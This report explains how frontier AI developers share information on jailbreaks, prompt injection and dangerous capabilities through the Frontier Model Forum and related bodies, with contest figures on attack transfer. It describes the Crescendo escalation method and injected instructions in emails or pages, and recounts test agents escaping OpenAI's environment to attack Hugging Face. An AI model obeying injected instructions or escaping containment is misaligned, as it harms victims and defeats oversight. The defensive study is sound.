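# How frontier AI developers share information about security risks

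## Why would competing AI developers share security information?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Six of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit through which they have agreed to exchange information about attacks on their models and about the models' dangerous abilities. SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, is not a member, though Reuters listed it among the signatories of the White House's AI accord in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are not members either.

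Frontier AI developers compete for the same customers, and a company usually tells its rivals as little as it can about its internal problems. Security is a partial exception in many industries because rivals often have the same weaknesses and face the same attackers.

The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sorts the information the Forum's members exchange into flaws, threats and capabilities of concern. A flaw is a weakness that compromises a model's safety or security. The usual example is a jailbreak, an input or series of inputs that makes a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A passage of text might, for instance, get a model to answer a question about nerve agents that it would otherwise refuse. Threat information covers who is attacking and how. A company that notices a group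 trying stolen passwords on the servers that hold its model could share the internet addresses the group uses.

A capability of concern is an ability of the model itself that could cause large-scale harm, such as being able to give substantial help with a biological weapon or break into computers. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a note by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes a case from July 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves with software tools) escaped the closed environment where OpenAI was testing them. Hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Any other developer about to run a similar test would want to know about this beforehand. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) notes that a developer may also revise its own safety levels and scaling policy when it learns of a new capability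 or risk elsewhere.

### Attacks that work on more than one model

Developers have a direct reason to tell each other about flaws, because an attack that works on one company's model often works on another's. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a public contest in which almost 2,000 people tried to make 22 models from eight developers break the rules set for them, and succeeded more than 62,000 times. The contest was organised by Gray Swan AI, a security company, and the UK AI Security Institute. When they tried attacks built for one model on the others, many worked. A single reusable attack produced violations in 45% to 58% of the tested behaviours on three Google models, and in 33% on a Cohere model and a Meta model. The organisers warned of correlated failures, in which one attack could make several companies' systems fail together.

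*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports more exact figures from a later contest. Indirect prompt injection is closely related to ordinary jailbreaking, but the attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page that an AI agent reads while working. In the contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model.

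Attacks transferred better from robust models to weaker ones than the other way around. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to break, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models, but only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Claude Opus 4.5.

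Forty-four attacks is a small sample, and all of these models now have successors. The transfer rates cover only attacks that had already worked on at least one model, so they don't measure how likely a new attack is to succeed. The contestants also knew more than most real attackers would, since they could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew which action they had to trigger.

Contestants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on the next, which Dziemian and colleagues note may have inflated the transfer rates. That is a fair statistical concern, but an attacker with accounts at several providers would probably do the same. One contestant contributed a family of 63 near-identical attacks that worked across nine models. This evidence comes from a contest with prize money, so it doesn't establish how often criminals adapt attacks this way.

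A jailbreak that works on one company's model can also work on another's. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that this transfer depends on how strong the jailbreak is against the first model and on how similarly the two models represent text internally. If they are right, a company's own safety training will not fully prevent its models from sharing flaws with other companies' models.

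The overlap has limits. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested models for universal jailbreaks, defined as those that succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. It found none in the latest Claude and GPT models or their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but found some in other developers' models. The testers may have missed some, and the test covered misuse by users, so it does not contradict the contest results on hidden instructions. Both results suggest that the companies with the strongest defences probably hold the findings that would help everybody, but have the least to learn from the others.

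### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response, though people often use "information sharing" for anything a company discloses about a risk.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous, before or apart from any incident | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
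| Direction | Among all participants | One way, usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

The Hugging Face attack could have called for information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. Information sharing would be OpenAI warning other developers that agents had broken out of this kind of test. Incident reporting would be formally notifying a government body, and incident response would be shutting the agents down and tracing what they had touched.

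Companies usually share information voluntarily, and report it because a law, regulation or order requires them to. According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies will hold back if taking part in a sharing group can expose them to a reporting requirement. The Forum would also keep the sharing of near misses and faint early warnings voluntary, arguing that a flood of minor reports would hide the serious ones. Its members have an interest in a narrow duty to report, since they are among the companies that would have to file the reports. Still, the argument about near misses seems sound to observers of aviation and nuclear energy, the two industries the Forum wants to learn from.

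[Correction: please delete the last sentence of the paragraph above, which is garbled and has no source behind it. The paragraph should end at "a narrow duty."]

### Why companies share too little

Economists were studying this problem some twenty years before the Forum existed, when the US government was encouraging industries to set up information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), bodies whose members exchange information about threats to their industry. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms. Firm 1 chooses its security spending, x₁, to minimise x₁ + P₁L₁, where P₁ is the probability of a breach and L₁ is the firm's loss if one occurs. That probability falls as firm 1 spends more. It also falls as θ₂x₂ rises, where x₂ is firm 2's security spending and θ₂ is the portion of its security knowledge that firm 2 shares, from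 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

In this model, sharing is free and neither firm profits from the other's breach, yet each firm shares nothing when left to choose. Firm 1 holds back because its help would let firm 2 cut its own security budget, and firm 2 would then have less to offer in return. If an outside body could make both firms share at no cost, their total costs would fall.

Suppose, using invented figures in the simplest version of the model, that two identical firms would each spend $10 million on security without sharing. If both share half of what they know, each spends about $6.7 million and is as safe as before. If firm 1 then stops sharing while firm 2 continues, firm 1 spends only $5 million and firm 2 spends $10 million again. Firm 2 gains nothing by continuing to share, and once it stops, firm 1's spending also returns to $10 million.

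Sharing also costs AI developers money, which makes matters worse. Suppose, again with invented figures, that five developers have the same flaw, and that developer A finds it and repairs its own model. Writing up the flaw, paying lawyers to check the text and risking a leak would cost A $1 million. Each of the other four would save $3 million by hearing about the flaw before an attacker uses it. Sharing would save the five developers $11 million overall (4 × $3 million, less $1 million), but A would lose $1 million, so it keeps quiet.

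A standing arrangement can help. If each of the five finds one such flaw a year and shares it, each spends $1 million and saves $12 million. But any one of them would do better by taking the $12 million and sharing nothing, and the others would struggle to catch it because outsiders rarely know what a company has found. Suppose also that A has much better defences than the others, so most of the flaws they find do not work on its models and each of their four reports saves it only $0.2 million. A then spends $1 million a year to save $0.8 million, so it has reason to leave, even though its own report is worth $12 million to the others.

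Gordon and colleagues proposed charging each member for the other members' losses, offset by a fixed subsidy, so that each firm would take into account the full effect of withholding information. The sharing body would need to know every member's potential losses and how each member's spending affects its risk, which seems a lot to ask of AI companies. They also cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it told an ISAC. This evidence is old and comes from outside AI, and the economists themselves called the data of the time largely anecdotal.

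*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reached a more hopeful result by including customers in its model. Buyers in the model trust a firm more when it works with a competitor on security, so sharing can raise demand and ease the pressure to cut prices. The benefit is greatest for large firms whose products are close substitutes, a description that roughly fits the leading AI developers. Without this response from customers, the firms in the model share nothing, and it is far from clear that buyers of AI models consider which developers share with each other. Even with it, a public body would have to offer further incentives to bring sharing to the socially best level.

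### What sharing can cost

The most obvious reason not to share is the loss of competitive advantage. A company that warns its rivals gives away work it paid for, and may save them from an embarrassment that would have sent customers its way. Gordon and colleagues left the incentive to win customers from embarrassed rivals out of their model so they could study subtler incentives, but they noted that it would discourage sharing by itself.

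Shared security information can leak. Gal-Or and Ghose recount how Next Generation Software Services cut its ties in 2003 with CERT, a US-backed centre that collected reports of software flaws, after claiming that CERT had passed its findings to third parties. They also describe a hacker who intercepted documents from CERT and posted details of a flaw in a Sun Microsystems product to a public mailing list. Leaked jailbreak reports are more dangerous because they may contain the attack itself. Dziemian and colleagues therefore restricted access to the attacks from their contest. They gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models (those anyone can download), gave the full set to the British and American government testing institutes, and published only 95 attacks, none of which had worked on a closed model.

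Liability and publicity both discourage sharing. A written warning shows that a company knew of a flaw on a certain date, which could matter if someone later sues over harm the flaw caused. The Frontier Model Forum says that sharing loses its value quickly when participants fear legal liability, regulatory penalties or competitive disadvantage. If the news gets out, customers may conclude that the company that found the flaw has the worst security, even when its rivals have the same flaw and have not looked for it.

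Antitrust law, called competition law outside the United States, forbids agreements and conduct that restrain competition, such as price fixing among rivals. It matters for security sharing because rivals who meet to discuss attacks could also exchange prices, costs, customer details or strategic plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes these from technical information about threats.

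## How do the largest developers share it today?

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange security information mainly under an agreement they signed in March 2025. Some also test each other's models, let government institutes examine their models, and publish attacks they have found. Three plan to set up a standards body that would write rules on how developers report incidents.

### The Frontier Model Forum

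Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. From the start, it had a mandate to create secure ways for companies, governments and others to exchange information about AI risks.

Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that the Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation with a policy against lobbying (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code covers business leagues and chambers of commerce, which serve their members' shared interests. Such organisations may lobby, so the Forum chose this policy itself. Meserole linked the policy to the need for trusted and credible channels between the industry and policymakers.

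Informing is hard to distinguish from lobbying. Meserole said he would not advocate specific policy measures, but he recommended clearer guidance on what competitors may tell each other under antitrust and export control law. Such guidance would benefit every member of the Forum.

### The agreement of March 2025

At first the Frontier Model Forum mostly passed on what its members had already made public. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. Over about a year, it also worked with members' experts and lawyers on an agreement that would cover more than published work. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* gives this history and says that all the members had signed the agreement.

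The agreement covers flaws, threats and capabilities of concern. Flaws include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the material a model learns from. Capabilities of concern include helping with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and acting autonomously.

Members probably leave out most everyday misbehaviour when they share flaws. The Forum describes the purpose as managing key risks to national security and public safety, and says it kept the scope small so that the right technical teams would get information they can use. The definition of a flaw is broader. It extends to anything that may compromise a model's "intended functionality", which, read literally, could include a trick that makes a chatbot swear.

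Only members of the Frontier Model Forum can take part in its information sharing. In May 2026, the Forum called this a first step and said it was working to include other frontier companies. It also listed nine purposes for which a company may use the information it receives.

| Permitted use | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve threat detection and build up intelligence, such as profiles of attackers |
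| Safe development of models | Adjust safety training, for instance with artificial examples that close a known gap |
| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for particular threats |
| Model evaluations | Design safety and security tests, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break a model) |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Advance research and make independent evaluations possible |
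| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures on safety and security |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Spot odd behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and repair weaknesses in the recipient's own systems |

The list does not include product planning, marketing, or making a model more capable in general. A company that learns of a vulnerability in a competitor's model may check its own model for it, but may not tell the competitor's customers. The limit on improving general capability is probably harder to apply, because training data that teaches a model to recognise attack code may also teach it about code in general.

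These limits are probably a large part of how members protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. A sender gives away less of commercial value if recipients can use its report only for security, and members have no reason to discuss prices or customers in a channel that is limited to flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum says it has built "legal and technical architecture" for both purposes, but it has not published the terms.

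A private agreement cannot exempt its parties from antitrust law. Meserole asked for guidance, which he thought would be especially valuable on adversarial distillation (training a model on a competitor's outputs). His request suggests that the members are still somewhat unsure what the law allows.

### How a jailbreak report could travel

Suppose a tester at Forum member A finds a series of prompts that gets A's model to write working attack code. The Forum's public statements describe some of what would happen next, and the rest is inference.

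The jailbreak clearly qualifies, since jailbreaks are the Forum's first example of a flaw. Sharing is documented as voluntary, so A may fix its own model and tell nobody. Who at A decides whether to share is not public. Presumably the security team proposes sharing and a lawyer reads the draft, which takes time and gives someone a chance to say no.

If A goes ahead, it can send the working prompts as well as a description of them. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, says that members may share "information and artifacts" related to jailbreaks, and that the exchange is secure and confidential. It is unknown whether the report goes straight to the other five companies or through the Forum's staff, and whether A can leave one of them out.

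An engineer at member B would probably try the prompts on B's model and then vary them, since an attack that fails as written may work after small changes. The agreement permits this as a vulnerability assessment. If some version works, B might generate several thousand similar prompts and train a filter to catch them, which would fall under safe development and safeguards. A competent team would probably respond this way, but no published case shows a member doing so.

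The Forum says that shared information has brought "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", which is some evidence that reports lead to repairs. It hasn't said whether a company B that receives a report of a flaw from company A would tell A if the flaw also works on B's model. A would want to know, because a flaw that works on both models is more likely to come from something they have in common, and A may then need to do more than block a few prompts.

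### What the Forum says it has achieved

In February 2026 the Forum reported that members had shared information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and "enhanced safety protocols". A jailbreak repository is presumably a collection of working attacks, which would be more useful than single reports because a developer can test each new model against the whole collection before release.

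The members also used the agreement to work together on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could come from an attacker or from someone with a good reason to ask. For example, a criminal or a defender might ask how a piece of malware avoids detection. The Forum says it has developed documents on emerging practice for how models should respond to such prompts in biology and cybersecurity, along with datasets for testing them. Consistent responses across models would be valuable because an attacker refused by one model can take the same question to another.

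In May 2026 the Forum called the first year's results "promising" and repeated that they included practical resources against misuse. Outsiders cannot check this. The agreement is unpublished, and the Forum's announcement, its two later accounts and Meserole's testimony contain no count of reports, response times or outside review. These sources also don't show whether all six companies contribute, or one or two supply nearly everything while the others mostly read. This gap is serious because the economic models of sharing predict that companies will hold back when nobody can see what they have found.

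The Forum could reasonably keep the attacks themselves secret but publish how many shared flaws recipients confirmed on their own models, and the median number of days to a repair. Neither figure would help an attacker much. Publishing only the total number of reports could mislead, since a member could send fifty trivial ones to look generous, and Meserole argued in his testimony that useful signals matter more than volume.

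Outside tests show that the members' defences still differ widely. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports a cost of about $278 to find a universal jailbreak for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro using publicly documented techniques, whereas the latest Claude and GPT models resisted those techniques. Google did not need a confidential warning to learn of them. It may have lacked the other companies' defences, or decided that adopting them would be too expensive or block too many harmless requests. In either case, more jailbreak reports through the Forum would not have been enough to close the gap.

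### A common scale for jailbreaks

A company that receives many reports must decide which to handle first, and until recently each developer judged severity in its own way. In November 2026 the Forum published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the software industry uses to rate ordinary security flaws.

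The framework applies to jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. An assessor gives each one four scores from 0 to 3.

| What the assessor scores | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing models or tools offer | The model attacks about as well as one with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one action or target and resists adaptation | Without redesign, it works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
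| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person has to steer the model | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it |

The scores feed into one rating for severity and one for likelihood, which together give a final grade from low to critical. Capability gain counts the most, since it sets a minimum and a maximum for the rest. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbroken model that floods a website with traffic until the site fails. Criminals already sell that service, so the jailbreak would score 0 for capability gain unless the model did it better. A developer should still handle a flaw that scores 0, but through its ordinary policies and security ratings.

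The jailbreak at member A would score high on gain and scope if it got the model to find serious software flaws that no other tool could find, and also worked for writing malware. It would score low on ease of discovery if the tester needed weeks and a privileged account to find it, but that score could rise within hours if someone posted the prompts online.

The framework closely resembles a draft that Anthropic published in July 2026, when it restored access to its Claude Fable 5 model after a suspension. The draft also combines four scores to rate a jailbreak from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is several times more serious than the one below, and assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it.

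Anthropic illustrated the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had let a model discover Log4Shell that month, before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. If the same jailbreak let the model find the same flaw today, the gain would be zero, because every scanner already detects it.

Anthropic's draft seems likely to have been the basis for the Forum's framework, though Tom's Hardware had no confirmation of this. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were helping Anthropic write the draft, and all four companies are members of the Forum.

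Rating jailbreaks by how much they add to what attackers can already do makes sense for deciding what to repair first. But when one developer releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of other developers' models add less, so those jailbreaks get lower ratings. The other developers would look better even though the public was no safer.

The framework is also narrower than the agreement, as it leaves out jailbreaks that help with biological or chemical weapons. As of December 2026, it is still a draft. Business Standard reports that the Forum will test it on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until December 21. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum advises against relying on it in the meantime.

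### Direct contact and publication

Forum members also deal with each other directly. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results that August. Testers from another company bring different assumptions and methods, so they may notice problems the developer's own staff no longer look for.

The exercise covered models already on the market. Testing before release would catch flaws earlier, but it would also let a competitor study an unreleased product, and neither company seems likely to allow that often. The exercise happened once and did not give the two companies a standing channel for urgent warnings.

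Publishing details of an attack makes them available to everyone at once. In 2024 Microsoft described an attack called Crescendo, in which the user starts with harmless questions and gradually leads the model towards something it would normally refuse. According to Business Standard, Microsoft said the method could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges. Any developer, whether or not it belonged to the Forum, could use the description to test its own models, but attackers could read it too. Publication therefore suits attacks that developers can already block, or that attackers probably know about.

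### Agreements with government institutes

The largest developers also give information to governments, including to CAISI, the US Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models. In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before and after release. Meserole told Congress in June 2026 that many frontier developers have their own voluntary channels with the US government, including with CAISI. He cited a Guardian report from May on a deal to review models for national security before release. That deal involved Google, Microsoft and xAI, the maker of Grok, so at least one company outside the Forum also has such a channel.

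The UK AI Security Institute depends on the companies' cooperation too, because no British law requires them to submit their models. In April 2026 it published an evaluation of the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A version of the model had solved a complex cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks.

An institute that tests several companies' models can discover that the same attack works on all of them, which no company could see alone. It could then warn everybody without revealing who found the flaw. But companies have to trust an institute before they tell it much, and Meserole asked for clearer rules on when the US government might have to disclose information a company had volunteered. A developer will hesitate to share a working jailbreak if a journalist might later obtain it through a public records request.

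ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that people in the industry think CAISI lacks the expertise and money to examine increasingly complex systems properly. They may be right, but some of them work for companies that want to run the alternative.

Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that the White House had not published its framework for reviewing frontier models, and that the only companies that had read it were large ones.

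Anthropic and OpenAI made a broader promise in November 2026, when they signed the Paris call for AI safety and security alongside six governments, including France's and Canada's. The companies that signed agreed to allow some independent testing of their models, give early warnings, and shut systems down when something goes wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that it is not yet clear how anyone would enforce the commitments, and that Google, Meta and the US government did not sign. An early warning to the French government would therefore not necessarily reach Google's engineers.

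### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body backed by the US government. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were in talks before September 12, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the work three days after Amodei's call.

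*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies had first wanted federal oversight. The fullest public account of what happened next is Li Jia's (李佳) *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that relays reporting by The Information. The White House considered a joint public and private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

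SAFA is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees American brokers. The comparison is loose, because FINRA works under a federal regulator and most brokers who deal with the public have to join it. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes SAFA as having no government oversight, and so far nothing would require a developer to join.

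SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, specify how developers should carry out their existing safety commitments, and accredit independent auditors. It would also write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents. Writing these rules is the task closest to the Forum's work, but Li's account doesn't mention a channel for companies to warn each other about attacks. If SAFA opens as planned, its members will probably still need the Forum's agreement to share those warnings.

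The working group has not decided whether SAFA should test models itself, how it would divide that work with CAISI, or who its members would be. Meta and many developers of open models would probably not be assessed in the first round, but SAFA would set the thresholds and could include them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that this would let three companies write rules that make it harder for others to compete. ETV Bharat reports that Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to be responsible for its own products.

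One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that such organisations solve much, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new bodies in response to public worry. The Forum took about twenty months from its founding to reach a signed agreement on sharing, even though only its own members had to agree. The founders of SAFA hoped to open it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of December 2026, there is no public sign that it has started work.

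## What can developers outside the Forum use?

When one Forum member warns another about a jailbreak, the warning does not reach Mistral, SpaceXAI or a start-up with ten engineers. Those companies can read what Forum members publish and join open groups that write security guidance. Neither replaces a private warning from a company that has just found a working attack. The most ambitious attempt to fill this gap, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), would collect reports of accidents with AI agents, but it is only a draft.

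### Who is outside

Start-ups are by far the most numerous developers outside the Forum. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that no start-up or smaller company is a member. Many start-ups rent a model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, so they get the supplier's fixes without learning what was wrong. A start-up that trains its own model, or adapts one it has downloaded, must find and fix flaws itself.

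SpaceXAI, the company that makes Grok and that many sources still call xAI, is not a member of the Forum, presumably for reasons other than a lack of money or staff. Just Security mentions personal rivalries as one possible limit on cooperation among the leading companies. It is not public whether SpaceXAI has ever applied to join.

Developers of open-weight models cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded, and users can cheaply undo a model's safety training by training it further. A jailbreak report is therefore less useful to these developers than to a company that runs its model on its own servers. A warning about a dangerous capability may be more useful if it arrives before release. Publishing open-weight models doesn't by itself keep a company out of the Forum. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) notes that Meta, Google and OpenAI have all published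 such models.

Companies outside the United States also face legal and political obstacles. An American developer that wanted to send Mistral or Cohere details of a dangerous capability might have to check export control law as well as antitrust law. Chinese developers face much greater obstacles. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, the three companies use the Forum to help detect Chinese competitors copying their models. They are therefore unlikely to invite DeepSeek to share information there.

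### Who could join the Forum

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists what an applicant must show. The last column below is an inference from the page's wording, because there is no public record of applications or refusals.

| Criterion | What the company must do | Who would probably struggle |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier capability | Show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale | Nearly all start-ups, and perhaps Mistral and Cohere |
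| Documentation | Acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish guidelines for assessing and reducing them | Any company without a published safety framework |
| Safety reviews | Show that it assesses models throughout their life, and that a review may delay or suspend a release | Start-ups with no separate safety staff |
| Research | Support safety research, including outside evaluations and independent studies of effects on society | Small companies, mainly for lack of money |
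| Contribution | Take part in the Forum's activities and help pay for its safety work for at least three years | Start-ups that cannot count on three more years of funding |

A company could be most of a year behind the leader and still meet the Frontier Model Forum's capability test. The Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model widely deployed for at least 12 months. The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities.

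Google's 2023 *Frontier Model Forum* announcement defined frontier models much more strictly than the Forum does now, as models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Read literally, that definition would have excluded almost every company except the current leader. The Forum says it deliberately made the present definition broad to include more companies that could contribute. But as of September 2026, the Forum's *Publications* page listed no new members since Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

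SpaceXAI would probably meet the capability criterion. Its agreement to let government staff evaluate its models also counts towards the research criterion, though the Forum would need evidence from inside the company to judge its safety reviews. To meet the capability criterion, Mistral and Cohere would have to beat the best widely used models of a year earlier on some reasonable set of tests. No criterion mentions nationality or forbids open-weight models, so a Chinese developer might meet the criteria, but representatives of the member companies sit on the Forum's operating board and would presumably have a say in whether to admit it.

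Documentation is probably not the main obstacle for larger developers outside the Forum. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of a Forum announcement from April 2025, 12 major developers had published safety frameworks by then. At least six of them must have been outside the Forum.

### Why outsiders hear less

Only members have signed the Forum's agreement, which allows recipients to use a report only for listed security purposes. Passing the report to another company is not one of them, so a Google engineer who wanted to warn a friend at Mistral would probably need separate permission.

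Getting that permission takes lawyers' time on both sides. Just Security reports that assessing the antitrust risk of a contact depends heavily on the facts, and that waiting for a lawyer can discourage researchers from asking at all. The burden is probably heavier for start-ups, which have fewer people to spare for legal review, but the article gives no count of start-ups that dropped a contact for this reason. The article recommends proposed legislation that its authors helped develop.

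Trust is harder for outside developers to get than legal advice. In its May 2026 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum calls information sharing "heavily trust-dependent" because participants both give and receive information. A company that receives a working jailbreak might leak it or have it stolen, and the sender has little basis for judging that risk with a company it doesn't know. Meserole argued that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than setting up new institutions. This is sensible advice for the six members, but it gives an outsider no obvious way to start a relationship.

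Developers outside the Forum also have less to offer, since attacks on weakly defended models rarely work on the best-defended ones. For example, Anthropic would learn little from the findings of a start-up with a weakly defended model, though the start-up would gain a lot from Anthropic's.

A company with weak defences can still have useful information. Hugging Face saw OpenAI's agents from the victim's side, and a company that hosts open-weight models can see how people misuse them once the safeguards are gone. Forum members cannot easily get either kind of information from their own tests.

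Few developers outside the Forum have an agreement with government testers. AI Law Wiki (2026) lists five developers with CAISI agreements as of May 2026, and only xAI is outside the Forum. Amazon and Meta are Forum members but are not on the list. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). Developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards so it could look for national security risks.

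A company without such an agreement does not get those tests. It may also miss warnings that result from them, though no public source shows that CAISI passes any on.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, has a more open body, the NIST AI Consortium. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) reports that any organisation with relevant technical ability may apply to join, and that the consortium had earlier brought together more than 280 organisations. Its six task groups work on topics including testing methods and chemical and biological security. Their work could help a start-up write better tests, but the consortium is not designed to share information about new attacks.

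### The Forum's plan to include others

In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Frontier Model Forum said it intended to pilot voluntary sharing with outside parties, "starting with other frontier AI companies". SpaceXAI would be an obvious candidate. A start-up with a less capable model would have to wait for a later stage, if there is one.

The Forum also planned to build other secure channels with governments and industry, and to share tools that are too sensitive to publish. In May it was still working to include other companies. The September list of publications includes no report on a pilot with outsiders. A pilot may be running in private, since a participant might not want to be named, but there is no public sign that any outside company has received a warning this way.

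It is hard to say how much developers outside the Forum are missing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an assessment of AI companies, said the details of how members implement and use the agreement were unclear. The Forum has published more since then, but no figures. Outsiders have access to its general guidance, including a June 2026 brief on security practices for AI agents, and can comment on its draft scale for rating jailbreaks.

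### Published threat reports and software flaws

Anyone can read the threat reports that large developers publish. The July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's assessment lists several by OpenAI, including one on an Iranian influence operation in 2024 and two on malicious uses of its models in 2025.

These reports can contain useful details. Meserole's testimony cites a Google report on the first known malware to call general-purpose models while running, using them to write malicious functions on demand. A small developer that sells access to its model could search its own traffic for similar requests. He also cites an Anthropic report on relatively unskilled criminals who developed and sold ransomware with AI's help.

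Publication has drawbacks for readers as well as publishers. The report may appear months after the attack, and the company decides what to leave out. It will often omit a working jailbreak, which a small developer would need to test its own model.

The industry has a much better system for ordinary software flaws, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher tells the software's maker privately and waits for a fix before publishing the flaw. In June, the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports open-source software, announced Akrites, a project to do this for critical open-source programs. It has a shared response team and a single disclosure process, and its backers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. Small AI developers benefit indirectly, because they rely on open-source software to train and run their models.

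This system works badly for flaws in the models themselves. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs explained in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that when an agent finds and uses access it should not have had, there is often no patch to issue and no flaw to assign a number to, and the agent may behave differently the next time.

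### ISACs, MITRE and the Coalition for Secure AI

Banks, hospitals and other industries share threat information through ISACs, usually under confidentiality rules. A frontier developer could use one to learn about stolen passwords or attacks on its servers. Ordinary ISACs are less suited to sharing information about jailbreaks, although they could warn companies about a dangerous AI product they use.

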